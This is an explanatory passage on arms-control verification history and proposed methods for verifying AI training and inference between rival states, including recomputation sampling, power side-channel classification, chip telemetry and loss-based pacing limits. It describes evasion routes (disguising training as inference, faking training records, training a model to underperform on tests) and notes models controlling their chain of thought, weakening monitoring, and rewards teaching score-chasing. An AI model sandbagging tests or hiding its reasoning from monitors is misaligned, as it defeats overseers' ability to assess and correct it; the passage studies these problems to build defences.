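The CIA also noticed a problem with the word "mockup". Soviet engineers built their first mockups after the government had approved a weapon for full development, but American engineers often built them before choosing a design, so the same rule would have stopped American work at an earlier stage. A proposal published alongside Pike's *Goals of the ABM Treaty* in 1987 would have avoided such labels by setting measurable thresholds for what counted as developing a component.

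### Nuclear tests and biological weapons

The test-ban treaties also restrict research by forbidding a visible step. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries can detect the flash, the sound or the radioactive debris. The treaty left out underground tests because instruments at the time could not always distinguish them from earthquakes, and the negotiators could not agree on inspections to settle doubtful cases. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996, which has not entered into force, bans all nuclear explosions and has a worldwide network of detectors.

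Neither treaty forbids designing a warhead. A test ban makes design harder, because engineers cannot be sure that a complicated new weapon works until they explode one. How much harder depends on the weapon and on the country's past tests. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without having tested that type, and countries that have tested many warheads can now use the results to check computer simulations of new ones.

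The Biological Weapons Convention, also from 1972, went much further in what it banned but created no inspectorate. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. The ban applies from the start of development, and whether it covers a piece of work depends on the work's purpose. A member that suspects a violation can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

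The Soviet Union joined the convention and secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. It placed much of the work in Biopreparat, an organization that supposedly made civilian medicines. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

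The Soviet Union also violated the ABM Treaty during this period, by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. American satellites spotted it in 1983, before it was in operation. The Soviet government did not admit the violation until 1989, and it then agreed to dismantle the radar. The United States thus had evidence of this violation within a few years, while evidence of the other, which satellites could not see, depended on an accident and a defector.

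Inspections might have helped. But in the 1990s, even after the Soviet programme came to light, the United States resisted routine inspections under the convention, partly to protect the secrets of its own biological defence programme.

### How much inspection is too much?

Coe and Vaynman built a mathematical model to explain why states so seldom limit their weapons, even though both sides would save money. In the model, one state may arm in secret and another monitors it. The first state will keep its promise only if the expected loss from cheating is at least as large as the expected gain:

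δ × [λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × G − k

- λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in one period.
- τ is the chance that monitoring detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded.
- S is the total value that the deal saves the two sides, which is the most the monitoring state can offer as a reward for compliance.
- G is what the first state gains by becoming armed, compared with being caught and punished.
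- k is the cost of the attempt.
- δ is the value of a payoff next period relative to the same payoff now.

The expression in square brackets is the chance that cheating ends the deal, either because the new weapons appear or because monitors catch the attempt.

Suppose δ is 0.95, λ is 0.1, k is 0.1, S is 2 and G is 8. Monitoring must then detect at least 27% of unsuccessful attempts in each period. If G, the gain from arming, doubles to 16, the required detection rate rises to 72%. A limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban because hiding a few bombs would gain a country much less.

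Satellites and spies are sometimes enough to verify compliance with a treaty. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited battleships without inspections, because shipyards built them in the open over several years. The same powers failed to limit aircraft, because a factory making civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers.

If outside observation falls short, the monitored state can admit inspectors. But inspectors may also learn where its defences are weak, which improves the other side's prospects in a war or an arms race. If they learn enough, the monitoring state would do better by exploiting that knowledge than by keeping the agreement. The monitored state's security therefore sets a maximum for τ, and the need to detect cheating sets a minimum. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no level of inspection will satisfy both states. If inspection revealed only whether the state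 was complying, there would be no maximum, and the model implies that the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

After the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and his Special Security Office. The office had hidden the weapons programmes and also protected Saddam, so inspectors who learned enough to confirm that the programmes had stopped would also have learned how to reach him, at a time when the United States was trying to have him overthrown. American officials took his resistance as a sign that he had weapons to hide.

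The United States and the Soviet Union found a way around the trade-off between verification and secrecy in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. The United States first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realized it did not want Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. The final treaty allowed more limited inspections, including permanent monitoring at the gates of one missile plant in each country. At the Soviet plant, a sensor could distinguish the banned SS-20 from the similar but permitted SS-25 without anyone opening the missile's container.

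Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could also inspect a state and report only whether it was complying. Both states would have to trust that party to report violations and keep everything else secret. Such trust would be difficult, since the CIA is known to have penetrated the inspection teams in Iraq.

The cases show that negotiators worried about the trade-off, but not how often it decided the outcome. Coe and Vaynman say the arms races they studied account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but the trade-off may have caused only part of those races. Domestic politics also matters. Soviet leaders accepted inspections in the 1980s partly because they had concluded that their generals were using secrecy to hide waste and incompetence. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty created by domestic political change, such as a new leader, can make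 arms control possible.

### Which technologies can treaties control?

Vaynman and Volpe use two variables to explain why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop and deploy it, and how quickly they could convert it from one use to the other. The less distinguishable the uses are, the more closely inspectors have to look. *Integration* is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors may find more unrelated secrets when a technology is widely used.

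| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Few obstacles to a treaty. Example: long-range missiles after 1970 | Inspection is risky but often unnecessary. Example: warships |
| Hard to distinguish | Close inspection is necessary but tolerable. Example: nuclear material | "Dead zone", where treaties usually fail. Examples: cyber weapons, drones, space weapons after 1970 |

Nuclear power shows why integration matters. The same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or for a bomb, so inspectors have to go inside. But they learn little there about a country's tanks, aircraft or other industries, so many governments have accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency.

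Anti-satellite weapons were harder to control, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and by the 1970s satellites served many military and commercial purposes. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the United States could not reassure them. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could create "an unacceptable risk" by disclosing information. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989. In the same years, the two governments signed agreements on long-range and intermediate-range missiles, so bad relations alone cannot explain the failures.

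Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. A military AI system may look just like a civilian one unless inspectors can examine its inner workings. States are likely to refuse such inspections, because the same algorithms could reveal secrets about many other weapons and products. Vaynman and Volpe predict that efforts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges". They suggest that governments regulate what states do with AI instead of what AI they possess, though they accept that a violation would be discovered only after the damage was done.

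That prediction goes beyond Vaynman and Volpe's evidence. They studied 24 weapons technologies but excluded components such as microprocessors and technologies that merely improve other weapons. Yet they describe AI as an enabling technology for many other capabilities, which makes it more like the cases they excluded. Only five of their cases fall into the dead zone, and one of those, modern biotechnology, has a treaty. They count it as support for their theory because nobody can verify compliance, which is reasonable but leaves few independent tests. Their argument also concerns telling military AI from civilian AI. Inspectors would not need to make that distinction under an agreement to limit the size of all training runs, though they would still have to find out what the chips were doing without exposing other secrets.

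### Where the comparison with AI fails

Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles while each other's inspectors watched. Building replacements would have required a factory, metal and fuel. AI developers can copy a model's weights in minutes, so watching a company delete one copy doesn't show whether others exist. A limit on the number of copies would be just as hard to check, although running many copies of a large model at once still requires many chips.

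A general-purpose model can also serve civil and military users without conversion. The same weights can help a customer fix a program and help an army find weaknesses in an enemy's software. Space rockets and nuclear missiles, by contrast, eventually came to look different because they had different jobs. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, an inspector can at least consider quantities, since tonnes of anthrax have no peaceful use, but neither the size of a model nor the number of its users reveals its purpose.

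Smith's boundary at field testing would also work badly for AI. Designers of a missile defence eventually have to test it outdoors. AI developers can train a model, test it and use it in their own research entirely inside a data centre. The closest equivalent to a field test is public release, and a ban that began there would not cover most of the development it was meant to limit.

In one respect, though, AI development is easier to observe than the research Gromyko had in mind. A physicist's calculations leave no trace outside the laboratory, whereas training a large model takes thousands of chips and megawatts of electricity. This gives negotiators something physical to count, as silos did in 1972. But each launcher came to carry more warheads under SALT I, and developers could similarly keep building more capable models under a fixed limit on training compute as their methods improved.

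## How could a rival check a declared training run without learning its secrets?

States would not have to choose between verification and secrecy if an inspection revealed only whether they were complying. A computer can come closer to this than human inspectors, who remember what they see, because it can test secret data, give out only the result and erase the rest. Researchers have proposed several ways to check AI training like this, and they tested some of the parts in 2025 and 2026.

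War on the Rocks, a website on defence and foreign policy, gives a deliberately demanding example of what a treaty might require. The United States and China would each have to declare in advance every training run above an agreed amount of computing, and let the other monitor it. The example assumes that both countries want to avoid surprises. A country that expected a large lead in AI to give it a lasting, decisive advantage would have less reason to sign.

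Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organization RAND, divide the verifier's job into four tasks:

- confirm that the developer ran its declared workloads as it described them
- confirm that those workloads obey the agreed rules
- confirm that the declared data centres did not also run large undeclared workloads
- confirm that there are no large hidden clusters of chips.

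A violator needs to defeat the verifier at only one of these tasks, so a monitoring regime is only about as strong as its weakest part. The last task covers covert sites, while most of the newer technical work concerns declared sites.

### Commit, sample, recompute

Repeating a whole training run to check it would cost about as much as the original. A verifier can instead repeat a few short pieces of the run, as long as the developer could not predict which pieces and cannot change its records afterwards. *SciCheck* (2026) describes a version of this for scientists who check each other's deep learning experiments:

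1. The developer divides the run into segments, each with the same number of training steps. For each segment it saves a checkpoint (the weights and whatever else it needs to resume training from that point), a list of the data used, and the weights at the end.
2. It puts these records through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string. Changing one digit of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody can work back from the string to the file.
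3. It combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one string remains. By publishing that string, the developer commits to thousands of records without revealing them.
4. The verifier chooses segments using a random number that did not exist when the developer published the string.
5. The developer hands over the records of the chosen segments, and the verifier uses the hashes to confirm that they are the originals.
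6. The verifier loads the starting checkpoint, repeats the training steps on the same data and compares the final weights with the recorded ones. *SciCheck* measures the difference relative to how far the weights moved during the segment.

Checkpoints of a large model take up a lot of storage. In *SciCheck*, the developer commits after each epoch, or full pass through the data, and can then delete the segments the verifier did not choose. Developers of large language models may use most of their data only once, so they would need to commit at shorter intervals. *OVIG* (2026) has the developer commit after training ends. It also makes the training task public, so that a committee of auditors can work out in advance what the developer should do in each interval. A leading AI company would not agree to publish its training task.

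Sharing checkpoints with a rival is also a problem, because anyone who holds one has the model. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a University of Oxford report, therefore proposes a neutral data centre that both states would build and guard. The developer's records would enter it encrypted, and only the results of the checks would leave.

Baker and colleagues describe how two rivals could share control of a facility for checking a training run. The verifier would supply, guard and operate the computers so that it could trust the results. The developer would control what left the building by limiting communications, supervising the operators, checking them for storage devices on their way out and, if necessary, surrounding the room with metal to block radio signals.

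If each check returns only "pass" or "fail", 300 checks release at most 300 bits, about as much as 38 characters of text. That is far too little to carry a model's weights, but even one bit can reveal something valuable, such as whether a developer uses a particular training method. The developer could insist on reading the test program first, but the more it knows about the tests, the more easily it can prepare records that pass them.

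The verifier also needs chips that can repeat the developer's work. If it buys the same type of chip from the developer's country, the manufacturer may have tampered with it. Baker and colleagues suggest asking the developer to convert its code to run on hardware the verifier trusts. Simulating the original chips in software would avoid the conversion, but one expert they interviewed estimated that this would cost around 10,000 times as much as using the chips.

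If the parties trust the chip's manufacturer, protected areas inside commercial chips could replace the special building. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), customers of an AI company use such areas to recompute blocks of training or inference. Matching hashes show that nobody has altered the records, and a numerical comparison shows whether the calculation was right. The company computes the hashes itself, but if it hashes a false result, the comparison will reveal this when the customer repeats the calculation.

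### How many segments must the verifier check?

If a fraction f of the recorded segments is false, and the verifier checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

With 1% of segments false and 300 checks, this is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%.

| Share of segments that are false | Chance that 300 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
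| 10% | Over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 3% | About 30,000 |

The number of checks needed depends on the share of false segments and hardly at all on the length of the run. If a developer divides its run into 10,000 segments, 300 checks repeat 3% of the training. With 100,000 shorter segments, the same 300 checks repeat 0.3%, but the developer has to save ten times as many checkpoints.

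Random checks are likely to miss rare falsehoods. If a developer joined the records of two different runs and presented them as one, only the segment at the join might be false. Checking 300 of 10,000 segments at random would have a 3% chance of including it. Baker and colleagues recommend also running a test that takes little compute on every segment, such as looking for a sudden jump in the weights.

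The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. If numerical noise caused 1% of honest segments to fail, an honest developer would have a 95% chance of failing at least one of 300 checks. Keeping that chance below 5% would require a failure rate below about one in 5,800 honest segments. The verifier can reduce false alarms by setting a wider tolerance for differences, but a dishonest developer can then hide small changes within that tolerance.

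A single failure should therefore lead to questions before accusations. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification, then moving on to focused investigations, more intrusive checks, a temporary halt at the data centre and partial penalties.

The formula covers only workloads that the developer recorded. If the developer records half of its training honestly and leaves out the rest, f is zero, and no number of checks would reveal the omission. The verifier needs other evidence that the records account for all the chips.

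### Can a developer invent a training run?

Sampling works if false segments fail when the verifier repeats them. But a dishonest developer might construct reproducible records of a run that never took place, perhaps to hide what data it really used.

Baker and colleagues trace research on this problem to Jia and colleagues, who proposed "proof-of-learning" in 2021. Repeating the training steps between saved checkpoints would show that someone had done the work of training the model. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit applied the idea to rules on large training runs and proposed that chips securely log values during training. A verifier could then check that a declared run reproduced the logged values.

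Also in 2023, Choi and colleagues looked for ways to prove which data a developer had used. They proposed several restrictions that an honest run would satisfy but an invented one would have difficulty meeting:

- The developer must start from verifiably random weights, so it cannot choose a starting point that leads to a result it prepared earlier.
- It must take the training data in a verifiably random order, which defeats any trick that depends on a carefully arranged sequence.
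- Each checkpoint should predict the data it has just trained on better than other data, because models briefly memorize recent examples.

Choi and colleagues tested some of these defences, though only in limited experiments. They also found in some training experiments that random variation from hardware was small compared with the signs of cheating. This suggests that a verifier using sampling could set a tolerance that catches cheats without accusing honest developers.

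Reinforcement learning is harder to check because the model produces much of its own training data during training, so the developer cannot put those examples in a random order beforehand. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier might instead check that the developer did not generate the examples in a way that helps it deceive, but this method is untested. This gap matters because developers now rely on reinforcement learning for many of their models' most useful abilities.

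The training code might also deceive a verifier by appearing to train a model while doing something else, or by including unnecessary work to account for time on the chips. A verifier can require the code to follow the usual structure of training, with separate parts that measure the model's error, calculate corrections and apply them. The verifier can then examine each part and replace some with its own versions. Baker and colleagues accept that someone may find an attack not covered by these rules, because no theory yet proves them sufficient.

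### Why do honest answers differ?

The verifier has to check inference as well as training, because a developer could claim that its chips were serving customers when they were actually training a model. Reinforcement learning also includes a lot of inference, since the model has to attempt each task before the developer can reward it.

A verifier would like to rerun a sample of declared requests and get the same answers, but rounding and randomness in the choice of tokens can change them. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but they perform billions of additions, and the order can depend on how many customers' requests they are processing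 together. A tiny difference can change one token and therefore everything after it.

One solution is to make the calculation repeatable. In *LLM-42* (2026), a server generates tokens in the usual fast way, then replays them in groups of fixed size so that the additions always happen in the same order. The server releases tokens to the user only after the replay confirms them, and goes back if it finds a mismatch.

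*DiFR* (2025) describes a test of whether a provider's answer differs from the expected one by more than numerical noise would explain. The provider and the verifier agree on a random seed, a number that determines all the random choices made in generating the answer. The verifier runs a trusted copy of the model on the same prompt and compares each token in the provider's answer with the one the copy would have chosen at that point. Because the seed is fixed, an honest provider's tokens should nearly always match.

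In tests, this method distinguished models quantized to 4 bits from correct ones within 300 tokens, with an AUC above 0.999. This means a verifier comparing one sample of each kind would rate the quantized one as more suspicious over 99.9% of the time. The method adds no overhead for the provider, though the verifier must still run the model. Customers without the seed and a trusted copy of the model have to rely on weaker tests.

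*DiFR* also has a version that compares compressed fingerprints of the model's internal calculations. This version needs fewer tokens, but the provider has to record the fingerprints while running the model.

Checking inference may be the most practical place to start. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, reports that proving which version of a model is running appears commercially useful and feasible with current methods. A company would benefit from knowing that nobody had tampered with its models, whatever happened in international talks. Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype that ties a model's outputs to its weights.

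Another approach, the zero-knowledge proof, would let a developer prove that it had done a calculation correctly without revealing the data, and nobody would have to repeat the work in a special building. But producing such a proof has usually taken many orders of magnitude longer than the calculation. According to the workshop account, researchers have narrowed the gap in the past two years, and it is becoming plausible that proofs will keep up with a frontier model's inference in the coming years. Some groups are trying to extend the method to prove how much computing was used in training.

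### Do the records account for all the chips?

Baker and colleagues call the check for missing workloads compute accounting. The verifier counts the hours for which the chips were active, for instance with electricity meters on the servers. It then works out how many of those hours the declared workloads explain:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × assumed utilisation)

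DeepSeek's published figures for V3 show why the assumed utilisation matters. The declared training accounts for all 2.79 million reported chip-hours if the chips ran at about 33% of their 16-bit peak. But a cautious verifier would assume a higher utilisation, so that a developer could not hide computation by running its chips more efficiently than it admitted. At 50%, the declared training accounts for only 1.85 million chip-hours, which leaves a third of the total unexplained even though DeepSeek may have reported everything honestly.

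Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help honest developers reach the assumed efficiency, perhaps with compensation. This would reduce false alarms, but a state might hesitate to teach its rival to train models more efficiently.

Small errors matter when a company has a large fleet of chips. One per cent of OpenAI's estimated computing capacity at the end of 2025 is about 17,400 H100-equivalents. At 40% utilisation, that is enough to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in less than six months. Baker and colleagues therefore consider external monitoring most suitable where a small undeclared share would do little harm. Such cases are rarer because most of the Claude models released in 2026 were disclosed to have used less than 10^26 FLOP.

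Power measurements can provide more detail than an hourly total. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, put a probe around the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 and measured the current ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 open language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier told training, inference and other work apart with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. The step at which training updates the weights was especially easy to recognize.

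Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings in which they tried to disguise training as inference in four ways. To test each disguise, they prepared a stronger detector using examples of the other three. The detector caught at least 99% of the training for three of the four disguises. A state trying to hide training would look for disguises like the fourth, or for new ones. The experiment also used one chip, whereas a frontier training run uses tens of thousands.

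An error rate of 3% is also too high for automatic accusations. If a verifier classified one recording an hour from each of 10,000 chips, it would get about 300 wrong every hour. The verifier could instead use the results to decide where to inspect, and combine many recordings from the same chip to reduce random errors.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the electrical current supplied to a chip to check whether the chip is doing the work its owner declared, as a treaty verifier would need to do. Training is harder to detect when a developer mixes it with genuine work for customers than when it runs alone, because most of the measurements then match the declaration.

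Chips also produce telemetry, or data about their own activity. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) collected this data for 152 workloads, including 59 training jobs disguised as something else. According to the paper, an earlier method identified inference with 87–93% accuracy but added 1,200–5,300% overhead, far too much for continuous use. Telemetry that chips already produce avoids this overhead. However, a state controls the chips that produce the data about it, so outside measurements are harder for a powerful adversary to manipulate, according to the workshop account.

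A verifier can also monitor the cables with network taps, which copy or fingerprint the data that passes between servers, or into and out of a whole cluster. The verifier can later demand the original data behind any fingerprint. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) aims to do this without a chip that both sides have to trust, which avoids one of the hardest problems between rivals. According to Baker and colleagues, taps on every link between chips would be the most informative, since taps farther away capture less, but manufacturers would have to redesign hardware that sits beside the chip or inside the same package.

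*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes limiting the capacity of the cables as well as monitoring them. Engineers could connect chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links within each group and slow links to the outside. The slow links would carry enough data to answer customers' questions but not enough for many groups to train one model together efficiently. At 40% utilisation, a single group of 128 H100s would need more than 60 years to perform 10^26 operations. A verifier could enforce this limit without seeing any code. However, better methods for training across slow connections would weaken it, and 128 chips are still enough to fine-tune an existing model.

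### Can the chips verify themselves?

A chip can record its own work more precisely than any outside sensor can infer it. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips already have protected areas that can certify the chips' work, a feature called confidential computing. In Baker and colleagues' version, chips would run only approved system software, which would issue a certificate for every workload and block any workload without one, so a developer could not leave any out.

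This works only if nobody can break into the chip, and past designs have proved vulnerable. A graduate student with a laptop defeated a certified Intel security device in 2020. By Intel's count, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's related technologies in 2024. A state would have the chips in its own buildings for years and could attack them physically. Software updates cannot repair flaws in the hardware, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

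According to the workshop account, existing features are also not usually suitable for large-scale training or inference with the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes of memory. A Chinese verifier may distrust Nvidia as much as an American one would distrust Huawei, and Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Simple sensors outside the chip are easier to build from older components, take apart and compare with an agreed design.

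### What can people find out?

Inspectors could start work before any of this technology is ready. Scher and Thiergart describe visits in which inspectors would count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to make sure none were removed. The inspectors could then check how much computing power a state had declared, but they would learn little about how it used the chips. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which produced Harack's report, notes that an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn almost nothing about its calculations without special tools.

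A large training run involves many people who could tell a verifier about it. Developers named 287 contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini, and those lists leave out many of the people who built and maintained the data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest showing selected staff some of their employer's declarations in confidence, so that someone who knew of a missing training run would recognize the omission. The developer would have to send many employees to regular private meetings in an office that the verifier controlled, so that attending would not identify anyone as a whistleblower.

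A government could respond by using a small, closely watched team. AI may make this easier, because a developer that automates most of its engineering needs fewer people who could reveal its work. Inspectors can also be a threat, so Baker and colleagues propose that the inspected side accompany them at all times, as states do in nuclear arms control.

Personnel can also support the technical checks. A state would need engineers to falsify a sensor or alter a chip's design, and any of them might report it.

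### How soon could this work?

The main reports broadly agree that a rival could eventually check large training runs without learning the developer's secrets. They differ on what is ready now and how long the rest would take.

| Report | Possible at the time of writing | Expected later |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart, November 2024 | Inspections, cameras, interviews | Most technical methods after years of research; one type of monitoring device designed and tested in under two years |
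| Harack and colleagues, 2025 | Agreements to share knowledge or pool resources, but not rules on what data centres compute | Rules on data centres after five years of serious effort; some external devices perhaps within months |
| Baker and colleagues, 2025 | Whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence, with uncertain reliability | Technical methods after progress on a list of unsolved problems; no date |
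| Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* | Methods of varying maturity | Practical arrangements after more research and testing; no date |

Harack and colleagues find that states can verify many agreements with existing hardware, but this finding applies to agreements such as pooling money for a shared project. They say that nobody could verify a rule about data-centre computing if states adopted it today. They hope this will change in the near future, partly through confidential computing, which they think states could extend quickly because leading chips already include it. Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips or the next generation could withstand attacks by a determined state. Their evidence on this point is stronger because it includes a long record of broken security features. The same chips may still be good enough for checks between companies.

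The estimates for external devices also differ more than they appear to. Harack and colleagues estimate that a focused effort could design, build and install the devices in "several months", but they admit that the cost and difficulty of a full network-based system are unknown. Baker and colleagues count what a full system might need, including a sensor or tap for nearly every AI chip, which would mean millions of devices.

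Scher and Thiergart are the most willing to rely on inspectors' access instead of technology. Access works well for locating and counting chips, but less well for checking a training run, because inspectors would need to see code and data that states want to keep secret. They also expected that a determined state would make it hard to classify workloads by their power use. Gargiulo and Kulp's results are more hopeful on this point, at least for one chip.

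Shih, Song and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western researchers, published their paper on November 24, 2026. They group the methods into oversight, proof and infrastructure, and treat the three as complementary. Inspections and interviews presumably count as oversight, recomputation and cryptography as proof, and monitoring equipment as infrastructure. The researchers present their work as a basis for dialogue and call for the United States and China to develop methods that both can trust. China would find it hard to accept a design that only American engineers had tested, even a good one.

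The reports are less independent than their number suggests, because Scher and Miles Brundage, a co-author of the RAND paper, both co-wrote the Oxford report, though its co-authors do not necessarily agree with every claim in it. All of the reports' proposals also depend on political will. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) treats verification as a technical question and warns that disputes over law, business and sovereignty may stop it before technical limits do. It also leaves open how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home.

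Until recently, few people were working on these problems. Baker and colleagues found that most of the research challenges they listed were receiving little or no attention in early 2025. A 2024 grant programme gave $4.1 million for devices that monitor AI chips, about what Anthropic spent on computing every hour in the third quarter of 2026.

Pilot projects have begun. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is combining network taps with *DiFR* on a rack of H200s. The startup Lucid Computing has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster, where a government-funded team tries to defeat it. That team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including the failures.

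## Could anyone verify a promise to slow AI development?

Inspectors can compare a training run with what the developer declared. A promise to slow down is harder to check, because the verifier has to know how fast the developer would otherwise have gone. Many people in the industry now talk about "pacing the frontier", but Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that no one knows what this means or how it would work. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, defines pacing as action that delays when companies develop AI of a given capability. By that definition, it doesn't matter when customers get the model.

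Suppose a company released four leading models in 2026 and promises to release only two in 2027. It still trains four, uses as much computing for research as before, and lets its researchers use each new model as soon as training ends. Anyone can count the launches and confirm that the company kept its promise, even though its development has not slowed.

Independent testers might eventually notice. If the company's models kept gaining two points a month on a capability index, each release would add 12 points instead of the previous six or so. But the testers would have to wait six months for that evidence, and the company could hide its progress by releasing a model weaker than its best.

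### Limits on pretraining loss

Pachocki published OpenAI's loss curve as part of a proposal for slowing AI development. As Kaplan summarizes it, labs would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and a lab would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. According to 机器之心, Pachocki chose loss because it sums up a wide range of abilities in one number, does not top out as benchmarks do, and may warn of abilities that nobody has tested for. Another reason is that a company can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

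Loss also matters for how OpenAI monitors its models. According to *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, September 2026), the company relies mainly on reading a model's chain of thought, which is becoming less reliable. One cause is that better pretraining makes models smarter even when they do not write out their reasoning. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that writing it out does not lower a model's perplexity. A low loss therefore reflects ability that a monitor may not see in the written reasoning, so it makes sense for OpenAI to limit how low the loss goes.

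Any limit based on loss would be a guess about where the danger starts, because nobody can yet say in advance which abilities come with a given loss. Overfeed.news reports that OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at a loss (log-perplexity) of about 0.76. But Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that no one on Earth predicted where on this scale particular capabilities would appear.

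Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it, partly because it doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. According to 机器之心, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279 but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's models show the same pattern. A limit of 0.89 on the company's scale would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, a more capable model with a higher loss.

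In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. A sudden fall in loss could alert a verifier to a strong new model, but a steady loss would not prove that a company had slowed down.

A company could also make its model's loss higher than the model's abilities would suggest. Developers usually shrink the adjustments to the weights towards the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss, but a company could change that schedule. It could also train the model on goals besides prediction, or switch to text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage instead of predicting it token by token. Kaplan argues that such changes need not weaken the finished model. Customers do not pay for a low loss, so raising it would do the company almost no commercial harm.

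His remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push labs to build smaller models and train them with much more reinforcement learning. Labs might also slip ordinary next-token training into the reinforcement learning stage. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments (practice tasks with rewards), and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to chase scores.

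Kaplan accepts that stronger pretraining has dangers too. OpenAI has found that its models can do more tasks without a chain of thought as their loss falls, and Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its chain of thought on request. Kaplan expects monitoring models to improve as well, and they may, but Pachocki's account of weakening oversight suggests that OpenAI's monitoring has not kept up so far.

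Even if both companies accepted a loss limit, they could not use the same number today, because their test texts and tokens differ. Kaplan compares only the shapes of the two curves. An auditor could correct for the tokens by calculating the loss per character:

loss per character = loss per token × number of tokens ÷ number of characters

Suppose one model splits a 1,000-character passage into 250 tokens and has an average loss of 0.90 per token, while another splits it into 300 tokens and averages 0.75. Both have a loss of 0.225 per character, so they predict the passage equally well. This comparison works only if both companies use the same passage, but OpenAI tests on its own private code. A third party would have to supply a new text and run the raw pretrained models on it. A company that wanted to look weaker could then train on less material of that kind. Mowshowitz would start by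 following each company's own models over time, which does not require a common scale.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with other measures: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research and how involved people remain. He argues that a company would find it harder to fake a low capability score, because it would have to weaken its product or lie.

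This argument is persuasive for models on sale. But an unreleased model has no customers to disappoint, and a company could train it to do badly only on tests. In August, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested that auditors could detect this by fine-tuning the model on the tested tasks to bring out hidden ability, and by using AI to search the company's research for signs that it had trained the model to underperform.

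### Counting how a company divides its computing

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would measure research by the computing it uses. Their scheme has four steps:

1. *Log.* The company records all the chip-hours it uses. Each entry for a research job includes its owner, code and data, and links to any other jobs or AI agents it started. An entry for inference includes the user's key, the model, the number of tokens and whether the output feeds into training. The company also stores the conversation, unless it has agreed with the customer not to.
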